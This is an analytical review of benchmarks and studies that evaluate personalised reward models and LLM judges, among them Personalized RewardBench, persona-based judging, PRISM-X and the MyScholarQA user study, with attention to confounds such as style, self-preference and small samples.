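The rejected answers' average helpfulness score of 4.30 is high, but the chosen answers are so close to the maximum that almost any flaw in the rejected answer decides the comparison. If the annotators used whole numbers, between 18% and 70% of the rejected answers in this area scored below 5 for helpfulness. A judge could get many of those pairs right just by preferring the more helpful answer.

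Some of the gap may exist because the annotators could see the criteria. Someone who knows what the asker wanted will probably find an answer that ignores it less helpful. Ratings from people who saw the question but not the criteria would show how much the answers differ in general quality.

### Accuracy without the profile

The main test gives the judges the question and the two answers but no profile, because most reward models aren't trained to use one. The table shows some of the results, along with those of two simple classifiers that use only the answers' style.

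| Judge | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier: function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Classifier: length, punctuation and similar features | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| InternLM2 1.8B (scalar reward model) | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2 7B (scalar reward model) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
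| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the profile and true criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best result without the profile is 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. InternLM2 7B, a much smaller model, did better than GPT-5.1 in all three areas.

That comparison may be slightly unfair to the LLM judges, which read both answers together and can be swayed by their order. Salemi and Zamani found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B changed its choice in 78% of cases when they swapped the two answers. Ma and colleagues shuffle the order at random, so a preference for the first answer doesn't systematically favour either one. But when a judge decides by position, it is right only half the time, which pulls its overall accuracy towards 50%. Scalar reward models score one answer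 at a time, so they don't have this problem.

When Gemini is given the true criteria, its accuracy rises to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that current reward models fail to infer. The high accuracy shows that the labels are consistent with the criteria, but the design almost guarantees this result, because Gemini wrote one answer to match a list of criteria and the other to avoid it, then judged which one matched. Counting the words each answer shares with the criteria would also help identify the chosen answer, since chosen answers overlap with the wording of the criteria 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as rejected answers do.

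A personalised reward model would have only the profile, and nobody knows how high a model could score even if it used the profile perfectly. The criteria come from the hidden description, which may mention needs that appear nowhere in the asker's earlier posts. For example, the student's posts might show a habit of seeking the supervisor's guidance but not mention the choice between research methods that the student now faces. Some of the 20 points may therefore be impossible to gain from the profile alone.

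### Adding the profile, with and without a planner

Pasting the ten earlier posts into the prompt made the reward models less accurate than they were without a profile. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, because the models learned to score answers to a question but now also receive a long record about other questions and have to infer what it implies.

The paper's remedy is a planner, an idea from LaMP-QA. The planner is a separate language model that reads the question and the user's past posts, then writes down the criteria the user probably has. It is trained on the LaMP-QA training set, where the true criteria are known. The reward model then receives the predicted criteria instead of the posts. This consistently brought accuracy back to about its level without a profile, and often raised it higher.

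Planning also helped with writing answers. In Salemi and Zamani's experiments, GPT-4o-mini's answers scored an average of 0.468 out of 1 on the criteria without a profile, 0.471 with the asker's past posts in the prompt, and 0.534 with both the posts and a planner.

It is less clear how much of the planner's benefit comes from the user's history. The planner also learns which criteria are typical in this dataset for a given kind of question, and that would help whoever is asking. There is evidence that history helps with writing answers, since scores improved as Salemi and Zamani increased the number of past posts from zero to ten. For judging, Ma and colleagues compared no profile, the raw profile and the planner. They did not include a planner given only the question, which would show what the history contributes.

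### Fine-tuned personalised models

Ma and colleagues also used each of five methods to train reward models from two sizes of Meta's Llama, and tested them in the three subject areas with and without a description of the user. The description improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter version. Its effect varied even within one method: the accuracy of PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences, rose 7.4 points on lifestyle questions with the larger model and fell 6.5 points on arts questions with the smaller.

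An ordinary Bradley–Terry model without the user description had the highest accuracy in this experiment, 71.2%. It was built on the smaller Llama and beat the same kind of model built on the larger Llama by almost 14 points. This gap is unexplained and larger than any effect of the user description, so training details may matter more here than personalisation.

These results are also weak evidence of how well the methods work as designed. The training data were filtered Chatbot Arena choices between generic responses, taken from PersonalRewardBench, an earlier benchmark with a similar name. The version of SynthesizeMe used here has no tested explanations or worked examples, only an embedding of a persona that another model wrote from the user's past questions. For SynthesizeMe and Bradley–Terry, the versions labelled "without profile" still received some user context. The comparison therefore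 measures what a written summary adds to that context, which could be very little even if knowing the user matters a great deal.

### How much can style explain?

Ma and colleagues trained the two style classifiers in the table to check whether the answers can be told apart by style. One uses only how often each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", appears in an answer. The other uses the answer's length, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and number of sentences. Since neither scored above 65%, they conclude that style does not reliably separate the answers.

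But 65% is well above guessing. Gemini's accuracy is 22 to 26 points above guessing but only 7 to 11 points above the better classifier in each area. GPT-5.1 beats the better classifier by half a point on arts questions and two points on society questions.

The classifiers may also have had the harder task. Ma and colleagues do not say whether they classified each answer separately or compared the two answers in a pair, as a reward model does. Comparing is easier, because an answer that looks doubtful on its own may still look better than the alternative. If the classifiers worked on single answers and their scores followed a bell curve, accuracies of 61% to 65% would correspond to roughly 66% to 71% on pairs. Many of the reward models scored in that range.

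However, the classifiers learned from the benchmark's own labels, unlike the off-the-shelf reward models, which may not use the stylistic cues even though they exist. Function words are also not purely stylistic, since advice to talk to a supervisor will contain more words like "her" and "with" than advice about research topics.

In a more direct test, Qwen2.5-32B paraphrased all the answers with different vocabulary and sentence structure, and the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the models do not depend much on exact wording. However, the accuracies this test reports for the original answers do not match those in the main results. Skywork 8B, for example, averages 68.5% in the main results but 62.0% in this test. This difference is unexplained and about three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing.

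Paraphrasing also doesn't change an answer's content. If a rejected answer didn't address whether to tell the supervisor, its paraphrase won't either. So differences in general quality, which the human ratings also show, could still plausibly explain much of the judges' accuracy when they aren't given a profile.

### Who wrote the answers and who judged them

According to the main text of *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every pair. It was also the most accurate judge when judging without the profile, and it was the judge that received the true criteria, which an older Gemini model had extracted from the askers' posts.

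The design protects against the simplest form of self-preference, in which Gemini would add a fixed bonus to the score of any text it wrote. Gemini wrote both answers, so both would get the bonus and it could not favour the chosen one. The bonus would matter if a different model had written one of the answers, and some other benchmarks do use a weaker model to write the rejected answers.

The judge could still favour the chosen answer if it interprets the criteria the same way as the model that wrote the answer. For example, "finding a middle ground" might mean a compromise between two research fields or a compromise with the supervisor. If Gemini tends to interpret it as a compromise between fields, it will write the chosen answer that way and reward the same interpretation when it judges. Its verdict will match the label even if the student meant a compromise with the supervisor. Even when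 given only the question, without the criteria, Gemini 3 Flash may favour answers that cover the same points the older Gemini model extracted from the post.

This is an inference from the benchmark's design, and none of its experiments tests it. Gemini's average lead over the next-best judge, InternLM2 7B, is less than four points. Either a shared reading or better judgement could produce a lead of that size. If a model from another developer rewrote all the pairs and Gemini's lead disappeared, a shared reading would be the more likely explanation.

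Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether written criteria protect against a judge's bias towards related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma judges still overrated Gemma answers on medical questions, while Llama judges showed no strong bias of this kind. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference in its judges, but tested only one model per family.

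The human ratings make it less likely that an idiosyncratic reading by Gemini shaped the labels. Annotators using the same criteria rated the chosen answer higher in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs, so Gemini's reading mostly agrees with theirs. But the annotators could not correct the criteria if these misrepresented what the asker wanted.

There is also some doubt about which model wrote the answers. The main text names Gemini, but an appendix on implementation names Qwen2.5-32B as the model for "benchmark generation". The main text is probably right, because it names Gemini explicitly where it describes how the pairs were made. The appendix may be left over from an earlier version, or may refer to the paraphrases, which Qwen did write. If Qwen also wrote the answers, the concern about a shared reading would apply less to Gemini and more to Qwen2.5-32B, which grades the answers in the next experiment.

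### Does the benchmark predict downstream results?

Ma and colleagues say that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in practice. They tested this with six scalar reward models and a very small generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling and to train the generator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen2.5-32B then graded the answers from 0 to 1 against the true criteria.

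| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (original generator) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

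The benchmark's Spearman rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. With only six models, these figures are very weak evidence. A random ranking of the models would do at least this well about 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% for PPO.

The main reason for the low correlations is InternLM2 1.8B. It scores close to chance on the benchmark but comes second in both downstream tests, and after PPO it nearly matches the top model. A developer who chose reward models by benchmark accuracy would have discarded it first. Excluding it would raise the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9, but the only reason to exclude it is that it doesn't fit the pattern.

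One possible explanation is that the two tests require different skills. The benchmark contains pairs of polished answers from a strong model, while the small generator writes poor answers that meet few of the criteria. Picking the fullest of its 16 answers may be enough to do well, since the grading credits each criterion covered and deducts nothing for irrelevant material.

Ma and colleagues emphasize NDCG more, a measure that gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. Their benchmark scores 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. In their version of the formula, the score depends almost entirely on which model is ranked first, so it can be high even when the correlation is only 0.26. A ranking with the right winner and the other five models in reverse order would still score 0.90. The high NDCG therefore shows little more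 than that the benchmark put InternLM2 7B first and PersonalRewardBench did not. A random ranking would pick the right winner one time in six.

Personalized RewardBench also reports confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on the 767 to 1,074 pairs in each subject area. These intervals show how precisely the benchmark measures the six models, but not whether the relationship between accuracy and downstream results would hold for other models. Six models is a very small sample for judging that.

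Ma and colleagues also ran PPO with no penalty for moving away from the generator's original behaviour. Developers usually include this penalty so that the generator cannot earn high scores with strange text that the reward model overrates. In 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, the trained generator scored lower than the original. With InternLM2 20B as the reward model, the trained generator scored below 0.01 on arts and on society questions but 0.21 on lifestyle questions. The PPO ranking may therefore depend largely on which training runs broke down, and little on how well each reward model captures personal preferences.

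### A Qwen judge for a Qwen generator

The judge and the generator in these downstream tests both belong to the Qwen family. As with the benchmark pairs, the ranking would not change if the judge scored all Qwen text higher by a fixed amount, because all the answers come from the same generator or trained versions of it. But a reward model could gain an advantage by favouring the same features of Qwen's writing that the judge does, whether or not those features matter to the asker.

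To defend the judge, Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human ratings on all 2,830 benchmark pairs. The two favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs and opposite answers in only nine. The judge scored most of the remaining pairs as ties.

Those pairs are unusually easy to judge, however, because one answer was written to meet the criteria and the other to avoid them. Ordinary answers are harder to tell apart. Salemi and Zamani had the same judge apply the same kind of criteria to 100 pairs of answers from two personalised systems, and it agreed with human annotators on 73%. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where a generator's answers become more alike in quality as it improves, and judges become less reliable at telling them apart. The 16 candidates from one small generator probably resemble Salemi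 and Zamani's pairs more than the benchmark's.

The judge also scored answers that met few criteria much higher than the annotators did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the annotators gave the rejected answers an average of 0.12, and the judge gave them 0.39. All six best-of-16 averages lie between 0.18 and 0.23, at the low end of the scale, where the judge seems to be least accurate. The ranking is unaffected if the judge overscores every answer equally, but if it overscores some kinds of answer more than others, that could easily account for differences of a few hundredths.

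In these experiments, the people who asked the questions did not grade any of the answers. Salemi and Zamani call them the most reliable evaluators, but explain that returning repeatedly to the same people is impractical and often impossible.

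## Checking the judge against the person it speaks for: a 2024 persona study and a 2026 research assistant

The most direct way to check a personalised judge is to compare its verdicts with the user's own. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) did this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, using four datasets in which people had already recorded a choice or written a text. The models they tested are now old, but later studies still use much the same setup.

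### Guessing a person's choice from a profile

The judge receives a user profile, a question and two answers, and predicts which answer the user would prefer. The profiles list up to about ten facts, such as age, education, religion and country. On PRISM, each pair consists of two chatbot answers that the person had scored from 1 to 100. Dong and colleagues left out pairs with scores within ten points of each other and shuffled the order of the answers. They also removed answers generated by the judge model, which rules out the simplest form of self-preference.

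PRISM is the only one of the four datasets in which people rated answers to their own questions. OpinionQA contains replies to American opinion surveys, and the judge has to pick the option a particular respondent chose. In the other two, the judge has to guess which of two texts the person wrote. The table shows results for GPT-4, which according to the appendix is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

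| Dataset | What the judge has to identify | GPT-4's agreement with the person | Agreement without a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The post this person wrote | 94.6% | – |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer this person scored higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | This person's reply to a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | This person's written reaction to a news article | 59.1% | 49.8% |

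Guessing would score 50%. Earlier work found that LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable for personalisation than researchers had assumed.

The high score on Personal Reddit doesn't contradict this. The dataset was built to test whether a model can work out personal facts from what someone writes. For example, a post about watching *Twin Peaks* after school points to an author who was at school in 1990 or 1991. If the profile gives a matching age, the judge only has to connect the two. Dong and colleagues compare this to checking whether one text follows from another, and doubt that it represents personalisation.

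The profile helped less than one might expect on the other datasets, and the size of the gain is unclear. The paper attributes its comparison with and without a profile to Cohere's Command R+, but the figures with a profile are GPT-4's. If GPT-4 also produced the figures without a profile, the profile added 4 points on PRISM, 6 on OpinionQA and 9 on Empathetic Conversation. If Command R+ produced them, its own gains from the profile were about 4 points on each dataset.

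### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues blame much of the low agreement on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the known facts about a person may not predict the preference in question. For example, it's hard to predict what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. A longer profile doesn't necessarily solve this, since nobody knows in advance which facts will matter for a given question.

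To test the idea, Dong and colleagues shortened the profiles. On OpinionQA, according to the published counts, GPT-4's accuracy was 63% with the full profile, 61% with three facts and 59% with religion alone. On PRISM, it was 72.7% with either the full profile or religion alone, so the other eight facts apparently contributed nothing. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM answers is often so much better that the profile hardly matters.

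The profiles in this study left out PRISM participants' own statements of what they wanted from a language model, which are probably more useful than demographic facts. So the PRISM result is better evidence about demographic facts than about profiles in general.

A judge with too little information may also rely on a stereotype. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open-weight models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, with and without a demographic profile. They compared the models' ratings with those of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. Without a profile, the models came closest to white, college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile had little effect on average, but it moved their ratings towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority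 groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

In one example, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to judge as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the upper half of the scale. Four raters are too few to show what women in general thought, but the model was clearly more confident than a rater's gender alone could justify.

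More detail about the person does not reliably help either. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), personas with demographic and personality details reproduced people's design preferences no better than personas with no features.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only verdicts rated 80 or more. Under the prompt, scores above 60 require strong evidence in the profile, and scores above 80 require direct and explicit evidence. They had also tried letting the judge declare a tie, but the models rarely did.

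With this threshold, GPT-4's agreement rises from 72.8% to 90.8% on PRISM and from 63.5% to 80.4% on OpinionQA. The percentages calculated from the counts printed beside these figures are slightly lower, at 90.0% and 80.2%. But only 120 of 991 PRISM verdicts (12%) and 480 of 3,015 OpinionQA verdicts (16%) pass the threshold. On Empathetic Conversation, only four of about 500 do. On Personal Reddit, about half pass, but they are no more accurate than the rest.

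On OpinionQA, GPT-4's certainty does seem to depend on how much information it is given about the person, as it should with this method. It gave 480 confident verdicts with the full profile, 239 with three facts and 10 with religion alone.

On PRISM, however, GPT-4 gave 92 confident verdicts even when religion was the only fact in the profile, and 88% of them were correct. A person's religion is rarely strong evidence of which of two chatbot answers they would prefer, so GPT-4 was probably responding to an obvious difference in quality. If so, the confidence threshold selects pairs on which most people would agree, which are the least useful for testing personalisation.

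This matters when researchers use the filtered verdicts to compare systems, as Dong and colleagues recommend. Suppose one system writes clearer answers and another adapts better to each user. If the judge is confident mostly about clarity, the filtered comparison will favour the first system, because the threshold discards the pairs that show the second system's advantage.

A threshold of 80 also means different things for different models, as the OpinionQA results show.

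| Judge | Verdicts with certainty of 80 or more | Accuracy of those verdicts | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 70.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Command R+ | 2 verdicts out of 3,015 | both correct | 61.6% |

GPT-3.5 was confident in almost all its verdicts, and its confidence did not predict which were right. Command R+ was so cautious that the threshold left no usable verdicts, except on PRISM, where it kept 149 and 89% of them were right. Anyone using this method therefore needs some real user choices to set the threshold for each judge and task, but Dong and colleagues propose it mainly for cases where such choices are unavailable.

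### How well do other people guess?

Dong and colleagues also gave the task to 30 American crowd workers. Three workers answered each of 300 OpinionQA cases, with the same profiles and instructions as the judge. Their majority vote matched the respondent's own reply in 63.3% of cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, a difference of three cases. Individual workers matched it 59.6% of the time.

On the cases where each was confident, GPT-4 got 38 of 48 right and the workers got 30 of 42. Dong and colleagues say GPT-4 surpasses human performance here, but a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

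The similar overall scores suggest that the profile is the main limit. Ten demographic facts may not determine what someone thinks about a survey question. But GPT-4 and the workers may also both have used the profile badly. One could test this by fitting a simple statistical model to the demographics and replies of thousands of other respondents. If the model also scored about 63%, the profile would be the limit, whereas a score of 75% would mean that the judges had used it badly.

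Either way, an LLM judge that agreed perfectly with these workers' majority vote would agree with the respondents themselves only 63% of the time.

Some researchers still validate their judges against third-person judgements. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes its LLM judge as a reliable proxy for human preferences over personalised responses. The evidence is 90% agreement with the majority vote of nine computer science graduate students, who compared 419 pairs of responses using other people's profiles. This shows that the judge and the students interpret profiles similarly, but not that the users themselves would agree with either.

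In *From Feelings to Metrics*, agreement between human annotators fell from 94% on ordinary prompts to 40% on personalised ones, and their agreement with LLM judges fell from 90% to 50%. The LLM judges still agreed with each other every time, but this means little because the sample was very small and the researchers had chosen personalised cases on which the judges agreed. The drop in agreement between human annotators is more informative, though also very uncertain.

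### Does stated certainty work with newer models?

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2024 experiment with newer models and the users' own choices. Evidence from related tasks suggests the basic idea still holds, with the same limitations.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests confidence thresholds on a current judge. When the judge compared pairs of responses, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 increased accuracy from 78.7% to 86.7% and kept 38% of the cases. That is a much larger share than GPT-4 kept in 2024, but this judge did not have to predict a particular user's preferences. When it rated single responses, the same change increased accuracy from 46.9% to 69.3% but kept fewer than 2% of the cases.

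Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, studied something closer to persona sparsity. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, three facts about a person and asked them to write something personal, such as a description of the person's apartment. Each model then marked which of its claims about the person the three facts did not support. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the same claims independently and found 35% to 49% of each model's claims unsupported.

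Within one model's output, the self-checks were moderately informative. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported claim, models ranked the unsupported one as more doubtful 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the self-checks to compare models was misleading. Qwen3-8B marked only 13% of its own claims as unsupported, but Claude marked 49% of those claims as unsupported, the highest share it marked for any model. Across all 12 models, those that marked the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims (a rank correlation of −0.60), though with so few models the interval runs from −0.90 to just above zero.

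This fits the pattern from 2024. Stated certainty can help sort one judge's verdicts, but a judge that sounds more certain isn't necessarily better. However, Sun and colleagues measured whether claims followed from the evidence, not whether a model could predict a preference.

Lee and colleagues instead trained a personalised reward model to estimate how uncertain it is about each user's preferences and moderate its predictions accordingly. In most of their tests, its predicted probabilities matched the actual choices better than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its uncertainty estimate has the advantage of depending on the user's record rather than on a model's self-reported confidence.

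### PRISM participants, two years later

A larger test of judges against real users came in 2026. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model
- the same model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants
- a version fine-tuned to adapt to each participant's own earlier ratings
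- a Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt

Kirk and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to play each participant. They gave it a profile containing the participant's demographics, their description of their values and their statement of what they wanted from AI, which the 2024 study had left out. The statements were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that theirs still reflected their preferences. GPT-4o read each participant's four conversations and ranked the models.

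GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model in 40.1% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in only 68.8% of cases, so GPT-4o got about a third of the way from guessing to that ceiling. When GPT-4o held its own conversations in the participant's place, it picked the right favourite only 32.3% of the time.

Averaged over all participants, though, GPT-4o's rankings were very close to the real ones, because its many mistakes about individuals largely cancelled out. The models' overall strengths calculated from the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.99. A high correlation is easy to get with only four models, but the strengths themselves were also nearly the same.

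GPT-4o's only error in the overall ranking was to place the model trained on pooled ratings first and the model adapted to each participant second. Participants preferred the adapted model, but only slightly. They chose its first response in 31.8% of cases and the pooled model's in 28.5%, and their final rankings did not separate the two. GPT-4o's ranking therefore correctly showed that fine-tuning helped, but it could not be relied on to show whether adapting the model to the individual added anything.

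### MyScholarQA: a research assistant with good offline scores

In the studies so far, people chose between short answers or rated conversations. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, looked at a longer task and asked users to explain what was wrong. They built MyScholarQA, a personalised "deep research" tool, meaning a system that searches the scientific literature and writes a report with citations. It has three steps:

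1. The user selects some papers that reflect their interests. An LLM uses them to write a profile of 25 statements about what the user knows, how they do research and write, what positions they take and whom they write for.
2. The user asks a question. MyScholarQA proposes actions for the report, such as looking for papers on a certain topic or adding a section on metrics. Some actions depend on the profile, while others are generic.
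3. MyScholarQA writes the report, follows the actions the user has approved, and highlights the passages where it did so.

The user can edit or switch off any statement or action along the way.

Balepur and colleagues first evaluated the tool in the usual way, without users. They took questions from an existing benchmark and paired them with the papers of computer scientists, who served as synthetic users. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the user's profile and had it choose between a set of personalised actions and a set of generic ones. The personalised actions won 91.3% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on which of four models had written them. The tool's finished reports also beat those of the other systems on three of five measures.

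An obvious weakness of the win rate is that the judge was given the same user profile as the model that wrote the personalised actions, so it may simply have picked the set that mentioned the user's interests. Balepur and colleagues are fairly open about this and describe the measure as a consistency check. Self-preference does not seem to have been a problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's own actions had the lowest win rate of the four.

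One of the researchers also checked the judge by rating a sample of the comparisons without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 93.3% of them. But in an early trial of the tool, five real users liked the personalised and generic actions about equally, at roughly 60% each. That trial was very small and used an earlier version. The users were also deciding which actions they wanted, whereas the judge and the researcher had decided which ones suited the profile.

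The one warning in the offline results was that personalised actions were compatible with the user's question less often than generic ones (72% to 84%, compared with 89% to 94%). The problem tended to be worse when the question was far from the user's own field.

### What 21 users disliked

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who regularly used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and thought aloud while using MyScholarQA for 90 minutes. The researchers were judging output personalised to them, since MyScholarQA based it on their own papers and questions.

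The participants made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied 73% of the time. One researcher sorted the complaints into 20 types, and a second checked 60 of the complaints and agreed with the first on 90%. The table lists the nine most common types, with each percentage showing the type's share of complaints about that part of the system.

| Part | What the user objected to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
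| Profile | A statement about the user in general that applies only to some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit that everyone in the field shares, such as listing contributions | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" when the user is Y | 12.2% |
| Action | Too specific, so that the report would leave out too much | 43.8% |
| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
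| Report | Too vague to be useful | 38.0% |
| Report | The wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of a requested action is missing | 22.8% |

Several of these errors come from personalising too much. An action that closely follows someone's past work can match their profile perfectly and still be useless for their current question. A judge that checks for a match with the profile would reward it.

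Balepur and colleagues say that their offline measures could not detect any of these issues, which seems a little overstated. One measure checked whether actions conflicted with the question, and another checked whether the report followed the actions. These measures found problems of the same general kind, but did not show which cases users minded or how much.

Users can misjudge reports too, because they can say whether a report seems helpful but may not notice what is missing from it. When MyScholarQA failed to highlight anything for an action, some participants assumed that no relevant literature existed, but the tool had made a mistake.

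### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

After learning what users disliked, Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could have identified those problems. Four judges predicted whether a user would like or dislike a profile statement, action or part of a report. They received the same context as the user, including the papers, the actions and the highlights. The prompt also contained six worked examples and a question about the specific type of error, such as whether the user would be satisfied with the technical terminology.

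For every output that a user disliked, the test set included two that the same user liked. One was chosen at random, and the other was the liked output most similar in style to the disliked one. A judge that always answers "like" is therefore right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than this on any of the nine errors. Giving the judges fewer examples, or none, didn't help, nor did removing the error definitions and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

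The result is less decisive than it sounds because the test sets were small. Balepur and colleagues included only errors with at least 50 examples, and the published percentages suggest that the nine sets contained between 54 and 129 examples each. They used a binomial test, which calculates how often a judge no better than the majority guess would score this well by luck. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. If the correction covered all 36 combinations of judge and error, a judge would have needed about 87% accuracy on the smallest set and 80% on the largest to pass, so a judge with a true accuracy of 75% would usually have failed.

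The experiment is good evidence that these judges were not highly accurate, but it doesn't rule out that some were slightly better than guessing. The task was also harder than judging a random sample of what users saw, because the liked outputs looked similar.

It would help to know how well anyone could predict a user's verdicts. Users may not give the same verdict twice, as the PRISM participants' inconsistent ratings suggest. Other computer scientists might also fail to predict a colleague's complaints, just as the crowd workers did no better than GPT-4 on OpinionQA. If so, the problem would be judging for another person, and replacing the LLM with an outside expert would not solve it. Some verdicts also depend on things that are not in the text. For example, 13.5% of the complaints about actions came from users who didn't believe the system could carry them out.

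The judges also gave verdicts without certainty ratings. It is still unknown whether their most confident verdicts would have beaten the majority guess, but testing this on the interview data could take fairly little effort.

### How far does the result extend?

All 21 participants were computer scientists who used the same tool, and their 1,044 judgements are not independent, since each person contributed about 50. The study is therefore limited evidence of how common each error is. People who ask for recipes or legal advice would probably have other complaints. These limits matter less for the finding that users noticed problems the researchers had not thought to measure, because a few users are enough to show that.

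A more serious objection is that nobody had trained the judges for this task. General-purpose models can be very bad at predicting an individual's taste, even when a trained model does better. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small Qwen model given a description of the user picked the headline closer to the user's own in 49.9% of pairs, no better than guessing. Using it to choose the best of 30 headlines improved the overlap with the user's real headline by only 1.3%, while a trained reward model improved it by 15.5%. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), an untrained Llama judge predicted whether users would play or skip a recommendation, and it predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the data were balanced.

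Both of these judges were small, so they are weak evidence about stronger models. But they suggest that the MyScholarQA result applies to prompted judges and may not hold for trained ones. Balepur and colleagues accept this and suggest training reward models on users' verdicts. Someone would still have to collect those verdicts first, and a few hundred complaints from one profession are probably not enough.

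### How often researchers ask the users

To see how common user studies are, Balepur and colleagues surveyed papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. They kept the 31 papers that had "personalization" or "personalized" in the title and proposed a new method or evaluation. All 31 evaluated their systems offline. The number that used LLM judges is 17 in the introduction but 18 in the appendix, and only 10 of those 18 checked whether the judge was reliable.

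Only two of the 31 papers ran a study with real end users. One, an earlier paper by Balepur and others, had eight participants. The other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a tool that recommends scientific papers. The search would have missed papers that describe the same work in other words, and one person did all the labelling. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is large enough that this hardly matters.

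Cost, the usual explanation, may be a smaller obstacle than researchers assume. Balepur and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 conference, paid participants $30 to $40 an hour, or roughly $1,000 for 21 interviews of 90 minutes each. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for 530 people. The researchers' time surely cost more, especially for the interviews, which they attended and analysed.

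## When a reward model grades text it steered: the Pref-LaMP experiments

Researchers can also check a system against text that many users have already written, which takes less time than interviewing them. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* for generators that a reward model steers as they write. Two of the reward models scored the titles they had steered higher than unsteered ones in 99.8% to 100% of cases, but the steered titles were hardly any closer to the ones the users had written.

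### Steering a generator token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In reward-guided decoding, the choice of token also depends on a reward model's score. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) is an early version of the idea, and *PAD* (2024) applied it to individual preferences. Rezk and colleagues used a method called ARGS, which considers only the most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

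score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ · r(v | x, y, u)

Here x is the question, y is the text so far, v is a candidate next token and u is the user. The generator gives v the probability π(v | x, y), r is the personalised reward for continuing with v, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

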